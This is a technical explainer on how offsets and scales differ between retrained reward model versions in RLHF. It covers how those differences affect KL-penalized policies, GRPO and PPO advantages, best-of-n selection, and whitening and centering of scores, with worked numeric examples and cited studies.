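An average margin doesn't show whether two models agree on individual answers. Eisenstein and colleagues examined this in a 2023 study with T5 models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they pretrained five models that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

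On ordinary test data, these models performed almost equally well. The largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 percent on helpful dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The differences appeared when the researchers used the models to select answers. In one test, each reward model scored 16 answers to the same prompt. Two reward models built on different pretrained models gave the top score to different answers more than half the time, for both tasks and at every size.

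Neither an offset nor a scale factor can explain these different picks, so the models must have ordered the answers differently. But some of the 16 answers may have been almost equally good, and picking a different one of those would do little harm.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during policy training and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between reward models built on different pretrained models. Developers who switch to a new base model between versions can therefore expect larger changes than those who retrain from the same one.

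### How much of the difference can an offset explain?

Banerjee and colleagues directly compared scores for the same answers. They trained one reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets, starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. They then froze the network, added nine more output layers, and trained all ten on the same data. They treated the ten output layers, each a list of 2,048 weights, as separate reward models.

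For each test pair in RewardBench, they calculated the variance of the preferred answer's score and the variance of the margin across the ten models. The scores are on a scale from 1 to 20. If the models differed only by offsets, the variance of the margin would be zero.

| Category | Score variance, median | Margin variance, median | Score variance, mean | Margin variance, mean | Share of score variance an offset could explain |
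|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
| Harder chat | 4.53 | 0.24 | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

A variance of 3.81 to 5.14 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points, so two of these models could easily differ by 2 or 3 points on the same answer. That difference is as large as many apparent gains in policy training.

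The last column is a rough estimate that follows from the means. Suppose each model's score for an answer is an offset shared by both answers to the prompt, plus a deviation that is independent for each answer and equally variable for both. The offset cancels out of the margin and the two deviations remain, so the variance of the margin is twice the variance of one deviation. The offset's share of the score variance is therefore

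1 − (variance of the margin) / (2 × variance of the score).

For chat this is 1 − 2.37 / (2 × 4.22), or 72 percent. An offset could therefore account for most of the disagreement in every category, and nearly all of it in reasoning. Subtracting one constant per model might remove less, because the estimate allows a different offset for every prompt.

The large offsets make sense because features shared by both answers to a prompt produce no training signal. The new output layers usually start with different random weights, so much of the initial difference in how they score those features will remain after training.

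Banerjee and colleagues take the very small margin variance for reasoning as a sign that the models agree more in that category, but it could also arise because the two answers in each pair have similar representations. All ten models use the same representations, so their margins can differ only to the extent that the representations of the two answers differ. Reasoning pairs had the closest representations in the measurements by Xie and colleagues, which would make the variance small even if the output layers had little in common. If the margins are also tiny, a variance of 0.01 could still change which answer scores higher.

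For chat, the median margin variance of 1.38 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Differences in scale could produce this if the margins are large. With an average margin of 4, scale factors with a standard deviation of 29 percent would be enough. With an average margin of 1, some of the ten models would probably rank the rejected answer first, and no change of scale could make the models agree.

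The design probably understates the differences between real versions, because full retraining also changes the representations. One of the ten output layers had already been trained in the first stage, while the other nine were new, so part of the variance may come from that layer.

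## What happens to training when a new version's scores replace the old ones?

If developers replace version A with version B and change nothing else, training with a KL penalty generally produces a different policy, even though B ranks the answers exactly as A does.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy π maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sums run over all possible answers. To find the best π, define

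π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. The probabilities under π* are those of the starting model, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

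Adding an offset C to every score for a prompt multiplies each exp(r(y)/β) by exp(C/β). Z grows by the same factor, so the offset cancels and π* stays the same. This holds separately for each prompt, so the offset can vary freely between prompts.

The offset raises the maximum of the objective, β log Z, by C. This matters for methods that use that value, such as value-incentivized preference optimization, which can train a reward model with a bonus for predicting that a good policy would score highly. An offset would increase this bonus without improving any prediction. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to prevent this by subtracting the value of a fixed calibration policy, which the offset raises by the same amount.

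Scale doesn't cancel, because the scores affect π* only through r/β. Multiplying them all by k has the same effect as dividing β by k. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore lead to different policies, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out.

In the running example, the best policy's odds of writing d rather than c equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(d) − r(c))/β). At β = 1, this factor is 2.7 under version A and 7.4 under version B. The table shows the best policies for a starting model that writes only these four answers, each equally often.

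| Version | β | a | b | c | d | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 86% | 0.93 |
| B | 2 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% | 0.44 |
| C | 2 | 3% | 24% | 9% | 64% | 0.44 |

If β stays the same, switching from A to B roughly doubles the policy's distance from the starting model. Doubling β restores A's policy exactly. No value of β restores it under version C, because C ranks b above c.

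The extra drift may be justified if annotators now have clearer preferences. But if the developers just trained B for longer, the policy moves further from familiar text without better evidence that the answers are good. Correcting a bias can also change the scale. Lamparth and colleagues note this for methods that estimate how much a reward model relies on a feature such as length and subtract that contribution from its scores.

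The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, which rarely happens when β is very small. At the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the factor favoring d over c would be e^1000 under version A, and the best policy would almost always write d under either version. Real training stops long before that point, and the scale matters mainly because it affects how fast the policy moves.

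### Fixing the distance instead of β

Developers can instead choose a target for the KL divergence and let β adjust. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this in some experiments at OpenAI because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. Their controller repeatedly updates β as follows:

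e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

β rises if the policy has drifted too far and falls if it has stayed too close. In the example, a target of 0.44 would give β = 1 under version A and β = 2 under version B, resulting in the same policy. But each update changes β by at most 2 percent, so doubling it takes about 35 updates, during which the policy can overshoot the target.

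A single β also can't correct a scale that changes for only some prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) shows that rescaling the scores for one prompt is equivalent to giving that prompt its own β. Suppose half the prompts are about code and half are chat, and all have version A's scores until a new version doubles the chat scores. To keep the average divergence at 0.44, the controller raises β to about 1.49. The divergence is then 0.64 for chat and 0.24 for code, so the policy learns more from chat and less from code than before.

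Matrenok and colleagues use this equivalence deliberately. They want the policy to solve a problem at least once in n attempts, and show that ordinary training achieves this if it multiplies the reward for each prompt by n(1 − p)^(n−1), where p is the best policy's chance of success on one attempt. For n = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and 0.004 for an easy one with p = 0.9. A retrained reward model could accidentally shift effort between prompts in the same way.

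Some developers also change the reference model when they change the reward model. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm GRPO, the iterated version sets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. If every round reached its optimum, the policy after two rounds would be proportional to

π₀(y) exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two versions. A version with doubled scores would therefore count twice as much in the final policy. Training on A and then B at β = 1 would favor d over c by a factor of e³, or about 20.

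Resetting the reference can have a large effect by itself. In single runs on a summarization task, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a win rate of 59.6 percent for standard training, as judged by a gold reward model. Resetting the reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5 percent. Retraining the reward model as well gave 68.6 percent with one retraining and 71.7 percent with two.

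### Reward variance and the speed of training

Reinforcement learning can favor one answer over another only if their scores differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences by the reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. An offset doesn't change the reward variance, but multiplying the scores by k multiplies it by k².

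Training is provably slow when the average variance V is small. The time needed to gain any fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), with the other settings held constant. Halving all the scores divides V by 4, which raises this lower bound by about 59 percent. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Optimizers such as Adam adjust each step to the recent size of the gradients, which should offset some of the effect of a uniform rescaling.

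Reward models can still differ in variance after developers put their scores on the same scale. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models to imitate a gold reward model, varying the share of training pairs that came from the initial policy. After normalization, the variance was 0.630 for the reward model trained only on that policy's answers and 0.314 for the one trained on none of them. They also built a reward model that ranked every answer as the gold model did but with most of the scores close together, and its variance was 0.111.

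They then used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores improved the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For roughly the first two epochs, one of the imitations even improved it faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across these runs, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models.

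Faster training after a swap could therefore mean that the new version spreads the scores over a wider range, or that it's better at telling the current policy's answers apart. Neither guarantees a better final policy. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer with the imitations, the gold reward leveled off sooner than it did with the gold reward model, and it sometimes fell.

### Which uses of a score depend on offset or scale?

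The KL-penalized objective is only one use of the scores. For each use, the table shows which of three changes to a new version's scores would affect the result.

| Use of the scores | Add one constant to all scores | Add a different constant for each prompt | Multiply all scores by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n answers to a prompt | No | No | No |
| Best policy with a fixed β | No | No | Yes |
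| Score minus the group's average | No | No | Yes |
| The same, divided by the group's standard deviation | No | No | No |
| PPO with the old version's value network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepting answers above a fixed score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepting pairs above a fixed margin | No | No | Yes |
| Ranking answers by the mean of several versions | No | No | Yes |
| Ranking answers by the minimum of several versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

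For the last two rows, the change applies to only one of the versions.

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes that only the ranking matters, so any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. The distance from the original policy doesn't depend on the scale either. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound on the KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16 with any reward model. Switching from A to B therefore doesn't affect best-of-n, but switching to C would change the choice between b and c.

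A fixed threshold is much more fragile. Suppose developers fine-tune the policy on answers that score above 1.5. Only c and d pass under version A, but all four answers pass under version B. Even if the average score stays the same, an offset that varies by prompt changes which answers pass, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found when they selected answers across prompts. A threshold on the margin is unaffected by the offset but still depends on the scale. If developers keep only pairs with a margin of at least 1.5, they discard the pair b and c under version A but keep it under version B.

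### Advantages within a group

Most reinforcement learning algorithms for language models subtract a baseline from each answer's score to get the answer's advantage. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments. To compute each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group containing answers a, b, c and d, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 under both version A and version B, so neither the offset nor the doubling has any effect.

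GRPO normalizes the scores before applying the KL penalty separately, so the reward model's scale doesn't affect the balance between them. If developers subtract the penalty from the score first, as PPO usually does, normalizing divides both by the same number, and the balance still depends on the reward model's scale. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the values of β in PPO and GRPO aren't directly comparable, partly for this reason.

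Dividing by the standard deviation also removes real differences between prompts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups have the same advantages after the division, although the differences are ten times as large in the first. Since scaling rewards up is equivalent to lowering β, the second group's effective β is one-tenth of the first's. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division changes what the algorithm optimizes, while subtracting the average doesn't. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

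*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports a test in which training improved faster and reached a higher peak when scores were not divided by their group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out this division improved both quality and diversity with a Bradley-Terry style reward. Its explanation is that when all the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it.

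*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case of dividing by each group's standard deviation, in which a system was trained to recommend items and the reward was the share of people who had named an item. If only one answer in a group matched an item, it got the same advantage whether one person in 40 had named that item or all 40 had. One run diverged, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47, but the division helped in other runs with a 2-billion-parameter model. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch is a compromise that cancels a uniform change of scale and keeps the relative sizes of the groups' differences.

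### A value network trained on the old scores

PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the critic (or value network), which learns to predict the policy's average score. After a new reward model replaces the old one, the critic's predictions are still on the old scale.

If the policy writes the four answers equally often, a critic trained on version A predicts 1.5. When version B replaces version A, the advantages of a, b, c and d are 3.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 9.5, when they should be −3, −1, 1 and 3. PPO therefore reinforces whichever answer it samples, even a, the worst one. In a swap from B to A, the critic predicts 8, and PPO discourages every answer, including d, the best one.

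An error in the baseline has no effect on the policy gradient when averaged over the policy's own answers, because its effects on different answers cancel. But each update uses a limited sample, so they don't cancel exactly. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied policies that train in several environments at once with one critic, whose predictions are too high for some environments and too low for others. Giving the critic a separate output for each environment improved the overall score on new levels of 16 video games by 40.8 percent. The mismatch from sharing a critic lasts throughout training, whereas a critic gradually adapts to a new reward model, so changing the reward model should do less damage.

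Many PPO implementations also subtract the batch average from the advantages. This removes an error shared by all prompts but leaves errors that differ between them. The critic can also be wrong about scale. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a task where rewards shrank about 500-fold during training, so a critic's earlier predictions became far too large even though the ranking of the actions stayed the same. Large scores also make a new critic's targets more variable and harder to learn, according to *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025).

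The usual remedy is to reset the critic or train it before the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* resets both the critic and the optimizer's record of past gradients at every swap. The critic's error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 samples, which may explain why retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples worked much worse than every 100,000. *T1* (2026), on training agents to use a computer terminal, describes a warm-up run that saves only the critic. The main run starts with that critic and needs only two more rounds of sampling to recalibrate it. GRPO avoids the problem because it calculates each baseline from the new version's own scores.

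### Combining several versions

Developers can also keep old versions and combine their scores, as Wolf and colleagues did in their simulation. In a plain average, the version with the largest scale has the most influence. Averaging versions A and C gives b a score of 5 and c 4.5, so b wins. If C's scores were halved to match A's scale, b and c would tie.

The offset also matters with the minimum. C would have no influence here because all its scores are higher than all of A's. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, even with their penalty to set the zero point.

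## What does whitening restore?

Whitening puts a version's scores on a standard scale by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation:

whitened score = (r(x, y) − m) / s.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that the version gives to a set of answers S. A whitened score of 0 means that an answer's original score equals the mean for S, and a whitened score of 1 means that it is one standard deviation higher. A whitened score therefore means little unless you know which answers are in S. Some developers use answers from the starting model and others use answers from the current policy, but a policy's average whitened score can rise as it improves only if S comes from the starting model.

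### Whitening on the same answers

Let S be the four answers a, b, c and d from the earlier table. Version A's scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, while those of versions B and C both have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.24.

| Answer | A, whitened | B, whitened | C, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| b | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
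| d | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

A and B now agree exactly. The same happens whenever one version's scores on S equal the other's multiplied by a positive number k, plus a constant C. The mean becomes km + C and the standard deviation becomes ks, so

(kr + C − (km + C)) / (ks) = (r − m) / s.

Whitening also removes the apparent gain of 7 points. The old policy's average of 2 under version A becomes (2 − 1.5) / 1.12 = 0.45, and the new policy's average of 9 under version B becomes (9 − 8) / 2.24 = 0.45.

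Version C has the same four scores as B, but with those of b and c swapped, so its mean and standard deviation are the same. If the new policy always gives answer b, its whitened average under C is 0.45, and the developers would see no change, even though version A gives b only −0.45. They would have to compare the versions answer by answer to notice the swap. The correlation between the scores is 1 for A and B but 0.8 for A and C.

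Whitened margins are no longer in logits. After whitening, c scores 0.89 higher than b in both versions A and B, although B's raw scores predict a stronger preference. Whitening removes that difference whether it came from longer training or from a real change in annotators' preferences.

### How OpenAI used whitening in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues collected human choices while the policy was training. They trained the reward model once before policy training and retrained it 19 times during it. For each retraining, they put a new random output layer on the original language model and made a single pass through all the labels collected so far. The policy continued training from where it was, so without a correction, the offset and scale of its rewards would have changed with each new reward model.

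The researchers normalized each reward model version's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's answers, to keep the scale consistent across training.

They spaced the retrainings evenly by number of labels, and collected labels faster at the start. With N₀ labels at the beginning and N in total, the target before episode n of the 2 million training episodes was

N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²).

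By this formula, half of the new labels arrive in the first 29 percent of policy training, so about half of the swaps happen then.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a detailed reconstruction of OpenAI's code, explains how the normalization works. Each reward model has two extra numbers, a gain and a bias, and its final score is the raw score times the gain, plus the bias. The code does the following:

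1. It sets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0.
2. It samples prompts from the task, has the starting model answer them, and scores the answers.
3. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores.
4. It sets the gain to 1/σ and the bias to −μ/σ.

On the four example answers, the gain and bias would be 0.89 and −1.34 for version A, and 0.45 and −3.58 for version B. The code runs this procedure before and after it trains the reward model. The model that writes the answers stays fixed throughout.

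This normalization sets the starting model's average score to zero, but the policy's average can still rise. A policy average of 2 would mean that its answers score, on average, two standard deviations above the starting model's average, whichever version of the reward model scores them.

Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless used human judgments to measure overall progress. At a constant rate during training, they showed labelers four answers to the same prompt, two from the starting model and two from the current policy, and recorded how often labelers preferred an answer from the policy. This win rate doesn't depend on any reward model version's offset or scale. The measurement required little extra labeling because the researchers could add the comparisons to the reward model's training data afterwards.

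They also had labelers compare policies trained with different reward models. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with repeated data collection 71 percent of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the starting model's answers. These evaluations have their own weakness, because the labelers came from the same company that supplied the training labels. The researchers called this "perilous" because a policy can learn to exploit quirks of the labeling process.

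### Whitening on the current policy's answers

Now suppose that developers whiten each version on the answers of the policy in training at the time. The old policy writes a and b equally often, and version A gives these answers a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The new policy writes c and d equally often, and version B gives these answers a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. In both cases the whitened scores are −1 and 1, so both policies have a mean score of zero. Yet version A predicts that people would prefer the new policy's answer to the old one's 86 percent of the time.

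Every policy averages zero on this scale by definition, so the average can't show whether a policy has improved or declined. The margin between c and d also changes, from 0.89 when the developers whiten on all four answers to 2 when they whiten on c and d alone. As a policy becomes more consistent, its scores move closer together and whitening stretches the remaining differences. If the KL penalty isn't rescaled as well, this has the same effect as lowering β.

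Developers still whiten on current answers because this keeps the size of the updates steady during training. OpenAI's 2019 code did this in addition to the one-time normalization. According to Hugging Face, it divided the rewards in every minibatch by their standard deviation but kept their mean. It then whitened the advantages, removing their mean as well.

Current open-source libraries differ in how they normalize rewards. Hugging Face's training library, TRL, has an option to whiten rewards during PPO, which is off by default. Its *PPO Trainer* documentation lists no setting for normalizing once on a fixed set of answers, so developers who want this have to build it into the reward model. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* describes an option that normalizes raw rewards by a running mean and standard deviation. These statistics change as the policy improves. If developers swapped the reward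 model during a run without resetting them, they would also mix the old version's scores with the new one's for a while.

GRPO computes advantages by whitening scores within each prompt. The settings in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* also let developers compute the standard deviation over the whole batch or skip dividing by it.

| Procedure | Answers that supply the statistics | Current policy's average afterwards |
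|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's one-time normalization | The starting model's answers | Free to rise or fall |
| OpenAI's minibatch whitening | The current policy's latest answers | Unchanged |
| OpenRLHF's running normalization | Answers from the run so far | Pulled toward 0 |
| GRPO | The current policy's answers to one prompt | Exactly 0 |

The libraries can still log the raw scores. Hugging Face advises PPO users to watch the average score minus the KL penalty, which should keep rising if training works. This advice is sensible while the reward model stays the same, but switching from version A to version B would also make the number jump. For its own benchmark, Hugging Face reports how often a judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the model's summaries. The rate was 64.7 percent after PPO and 33.0 percent before.

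### Could developers adjust β instead?

In *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO*, liujch1998 (2023) argues that neither procedure is necessary. For normalization with a fixed mean and standard deviation, this follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Offsets cancel in that formula and only r/β matters, so dividing the scores by s is equivalent to multiplying β by s.

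Training on version A's whitened scores with β = 1 is the same as training on its raw scores with β = 1.12. For version B, the equivalent β for raw scores is 2.24. Whitening thus doubles the effective β when B replaces A, which is the correction needed to get the same policy from both.

Developers using a single reward model have to choose β anyway, so normalization gives them nothing they couldn't get by tuning it. Normalization is much more useful when the reward model is retrained 19 times in one run, because developers would otherwise have to find a new β after every swap.

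The argument is weaker for minibatch whitening. liujch1998 acknowledges that the mean and standard deviation vary between batches, and suggests using large batches. If the scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from n independent answers typically has a relative error of about 1/√(2n). That is 9 percent for 64 answers and 3 percent for 512, the batch size that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarization.

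Answer length is also a problem, because PPO code usually whitens the rewards of individual tokens. The last token of an answer receives the reward model's score, and the other tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty. Suppose a batch contains answers a, b, c and d, each 24 tokens long, and the KL penalty is small enough to ignore. The batch then has 96 rewards, of which 92 are zero.

The standard deviation of these 96 rewards is 0.38 under version A and 1.66 under version B. B's standard deviation is 4.4 times A's, although its margins are only twice as large, because B's offset moves all four scores further from the zeros. After whitening, the margin between neighboring answers is 2.65 under A and 1.20 under B. Whitening was supposed to make these margins equal, but B's is now less than half of A's. Whitening the advantages later can correct this if the critic has adjusted to the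 new rewards.

Whitening can't correct the effect on length. Because it keeps the mean, it turns each zero into a small constant, about −0.10 under A and 0.13 under B. liujch1998 expects the critic to learn these constants by predicting roughly how many tokens remain. That works if all answers have the same length, as they did when OpenAI's code sampled them. If the policy can control the length, longer answers receive more of the constants. Ten extra tokens would add about 1.3 to an answer's total reward under B, more than the margin between c and d, and subtract about 1.0 under A.

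### Prompt offsets distort the standard deviation

The starting model's answers avoid the problems of the current policy's answers, but a reference set normally covers many prompts. The variance of the scores on such a set has two parts:

s² = W + O,

where W is the average variance among answers to the same prompt and O is the variance of the prompts' average scores. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix O, because each prompt can have its own offset. Retraining can therefore change s without changing a single margin.

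If a reference set has two prompts and version A scores the four answers to each at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the overall standard deviation is 1.12. A retrained version gives the same scores for the first prompt but adds 6 to every score for the second. Both versions predict exactly the same choices, but the new one's standard deviation is 3.20. Whitening shrinks the margin between neighboring answers to 0.89 for version A and to 0.31 for the new version.

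The two versions had the same scale before whitening, and whitening made them differ by almost a factor of three. At β = 1, the new version would train the policy as if β had risen from 1.12 to 3.20. The developers might conclude that the policy learns more slowly from the new reward model, when only the offset of one prompt has changed. The opposite error can occur when two versions have the same overall standard deviation but different margins, because one has larger prompt offsets and the other has more spread within each prompt.

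Developers can avoid this distortion by subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the standard deviation. In the example, both versions then have a standard deviation of 1.12. This method needs at least two answers per prompt.

Whitening with one mean per version also leaves the prompt offsets in the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze panels of judges, which can be reward models or language models. They standardize each judge with its own mean and scale, computed on data kept separate from training, answer selection and the final evaluation. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean score. Even after standardization, the expected disagreement on a prompt includes a term for the differences between the judges' prompt offsets.

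For two judges whose offsets on a prompt differ by δ, this term is δ²/4. If δ is 1, their measured disagreement is 0.25 even when they agree on every margin. Someone comparing two whitened versions on the same answers could mistake this for a difference in judgment.

The offsets may well be large in practice. They could explain most of the disagreement between the ten models that Banerjee and colleagues compared, although some of it could come from a constant offset for each model, which whitening removes. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit on 5,000 prompts in which differences between prompts dominated the overall agreement between a judge's scores and the labels.

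### When the policy leaves the reference answers behind

The mean and standard deviation from the starting model's answers correct another policy's scores only if the same offset and scale apply to that policy's answers. This becomes less certain as the policy improves. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also whitened a combined reward score, and they kept collecting preference data as their policy improved. With such data, each new reward model version learns from answers that earlier versions never saw, and the versions are most likely to differ on those answers.

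For example, suppose a later policy writes two much better answers, g and h. Version A scores them at 6 and 7, while version B, which has learned from comparisons between answers like these, scores them at 17 and 25. After whitening, A and B still agree perfectly on the four reference answers, and both give g a score of 4.0. But h gets 4.9 under A and 7.6 under B. A policy that switched from g to h would gain 0.9 standard deviations under A and 3.6 under B, and we can't tell from the reference answers which is right.

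Distance also magnifies sampling error. If developers draw new answers from the starting model for every version, the mean and standard deviation will vary by chance. For n independent answers with roughly normal scores, the resulting standard error in a whitened score of z is about

√((1 + z²/2) / n).

With 200 answers, this error is 0.07 for a policy at the starting model's level and 0.21 for a policy four standard deviations above it. Developers can avoid most of it by saving one set of answers and scoring it with every version. The whitened scores of two versions that differ only in offset and scale then agree exactly, whichever answers are in the set.

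A larger set of the starting model's answers makes the mean and standard deviation more precise, but it doesn't help with answers like g and h. Developers could replace the set with answers from a recent policy, which would show how the new version scores the kind of text the policy now writes. But zero would then be the recent policy's average score, so they couldn't directly compare the new whitened scores with the old ones.

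## What does setting the zero at reference answers restore?

Whitening divides by a standard deviation that retraining can change even when every margin stays the same. Centering only subtracts the score of some reference answers, so a centered score is how far an answer scores above or below the references, in that reward model version's own units.

In the running example, let answer a be the reference.

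| Answer | A, centered | B, centered | C, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| c | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| d | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Centering removes the constant that version B adds to the scores, but the scores are still doubled. The old policy's average under version A stays at 2, and the new policy's average under version B falls from 9 to 4. The apparent gain shrinks from 7 points to 2, although the true gain is zero.

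If B's scores equal k times A's plus a constant, the centered scores satisfy

r_B(y) − r_B(reference) = k (r_A(y) − r_A(reference)).

The versions give the reference the same score, and the gap between their scores for any other answer grows in proportion to that answer's distance from the reference. The remaining error therefore depends on which reference the developers pick. With c as the reference, both policies average 0 and the false gain disappears. With d, they average −1 and −2, and the policy seems to have become worse. Both versions still agree on whether a policy scores above or below the reference, because a change of scale can't alter the sign. To remove the doubling as well, the developers would need a second reference point at a different level of quality.

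Centering doesn't help with version C. If the new policy always writes b, its centered average is 4 under version C, as it is under version B, although version A scores b below the old policy's average.

### One constant for all prompts

OpenAI's early RLHF projects subtracted the same number from every score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shifted the trained reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries in the dataset averaged 0. It also judged each policy by how often people preferred the policy's summaries to those references, so the scores and the human evaluation had the same point of comparison.

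*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. Before training the policy, the researchers added a bias to the reward model's scores so that answers labelers had written to demonstrate good behavior had a mean score of 0. If developers save these answers, they can shift the scores of every new version so that the same answers average 0.

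Since offsets don't change the best policy under the KL penalty, the constant mainly makes the average score easier to read. An average of 1 means the policy's answers score one point above the references, but converting that point into a win probability requires the right scale.

A single constant can also deal with prompt offsets if the references and the policy answer the same prompts. The difference between their averages is then

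average over prompts of [r(x, policy's answer) − r(x, reference)],

and C(x) cancels within each bracket. With different prompts, it doesn't. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, some of which labelers had written themselves, while policy training used about 31,000 prompts that all came from users of OpenAI's programming interface.

This could mislead if, for example, retraining adds 5 to every score on code prompts and subtracts 3 from every score on chat prompts. If three-quarters of the demonstrations are chat, their mean score falls by 1. If the policy's prompts are half code and half chat, its mean score rises by 1. The policy's centered average therefore rises by 2, although the margins between responses to the same prompt haven't changed.

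### A constant for each prompt

Developers can remove every prompt offset separately by collecting m reference answers to each prompt and subtracting their mean score:

centered score = r(x, y) − (1/m) Σ r(x, reference i).

C(x) cancels because it appears in both terms, but the result depends on which references the developers sampled. If the scores of possible reference answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of w, the mean of m independent samples has a standard error of w/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many references. If w = 1.12, as it is for the four answers under version A, the standard error is 1.12 for one reference, 0.56 for four and 0.32 for twelve.

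The error acts as a new prompt offset, so it matters only when developers compare answers to different prompts. Averaging a policy's scores over P prompts reduces the error to w/√(mP), which is only 0.05 for 500 prompts with one reference each.

As with whitening, developers can keep this sampling error out of comparisons between versions by saving the reference answers and reusing them, even if there is only one per prompt. The error still affects where the zero lies, but both versions have their zero at the same answers.

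The zero also depends on which models generate the reference answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled twelve references per prompt, six each from two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They estimated that sampling error made up only 2 to 4 percent of the variance in the twelve-answer means. Those figures imply 20 to 33 percent with one reference. But using only the six Qwen answers changed up to 17 percent of a reward model's selections across prompts. More samples from the same model don't remove that dependence, because different prompts are hard for each reference model.

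### Setting the zero during training

Developers can also build the zero into the reward model by adding a penalty to the loss. For a pair with a chosen and a rejected answer, the loss becomes

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ (r(chosen) + r(rejected))².

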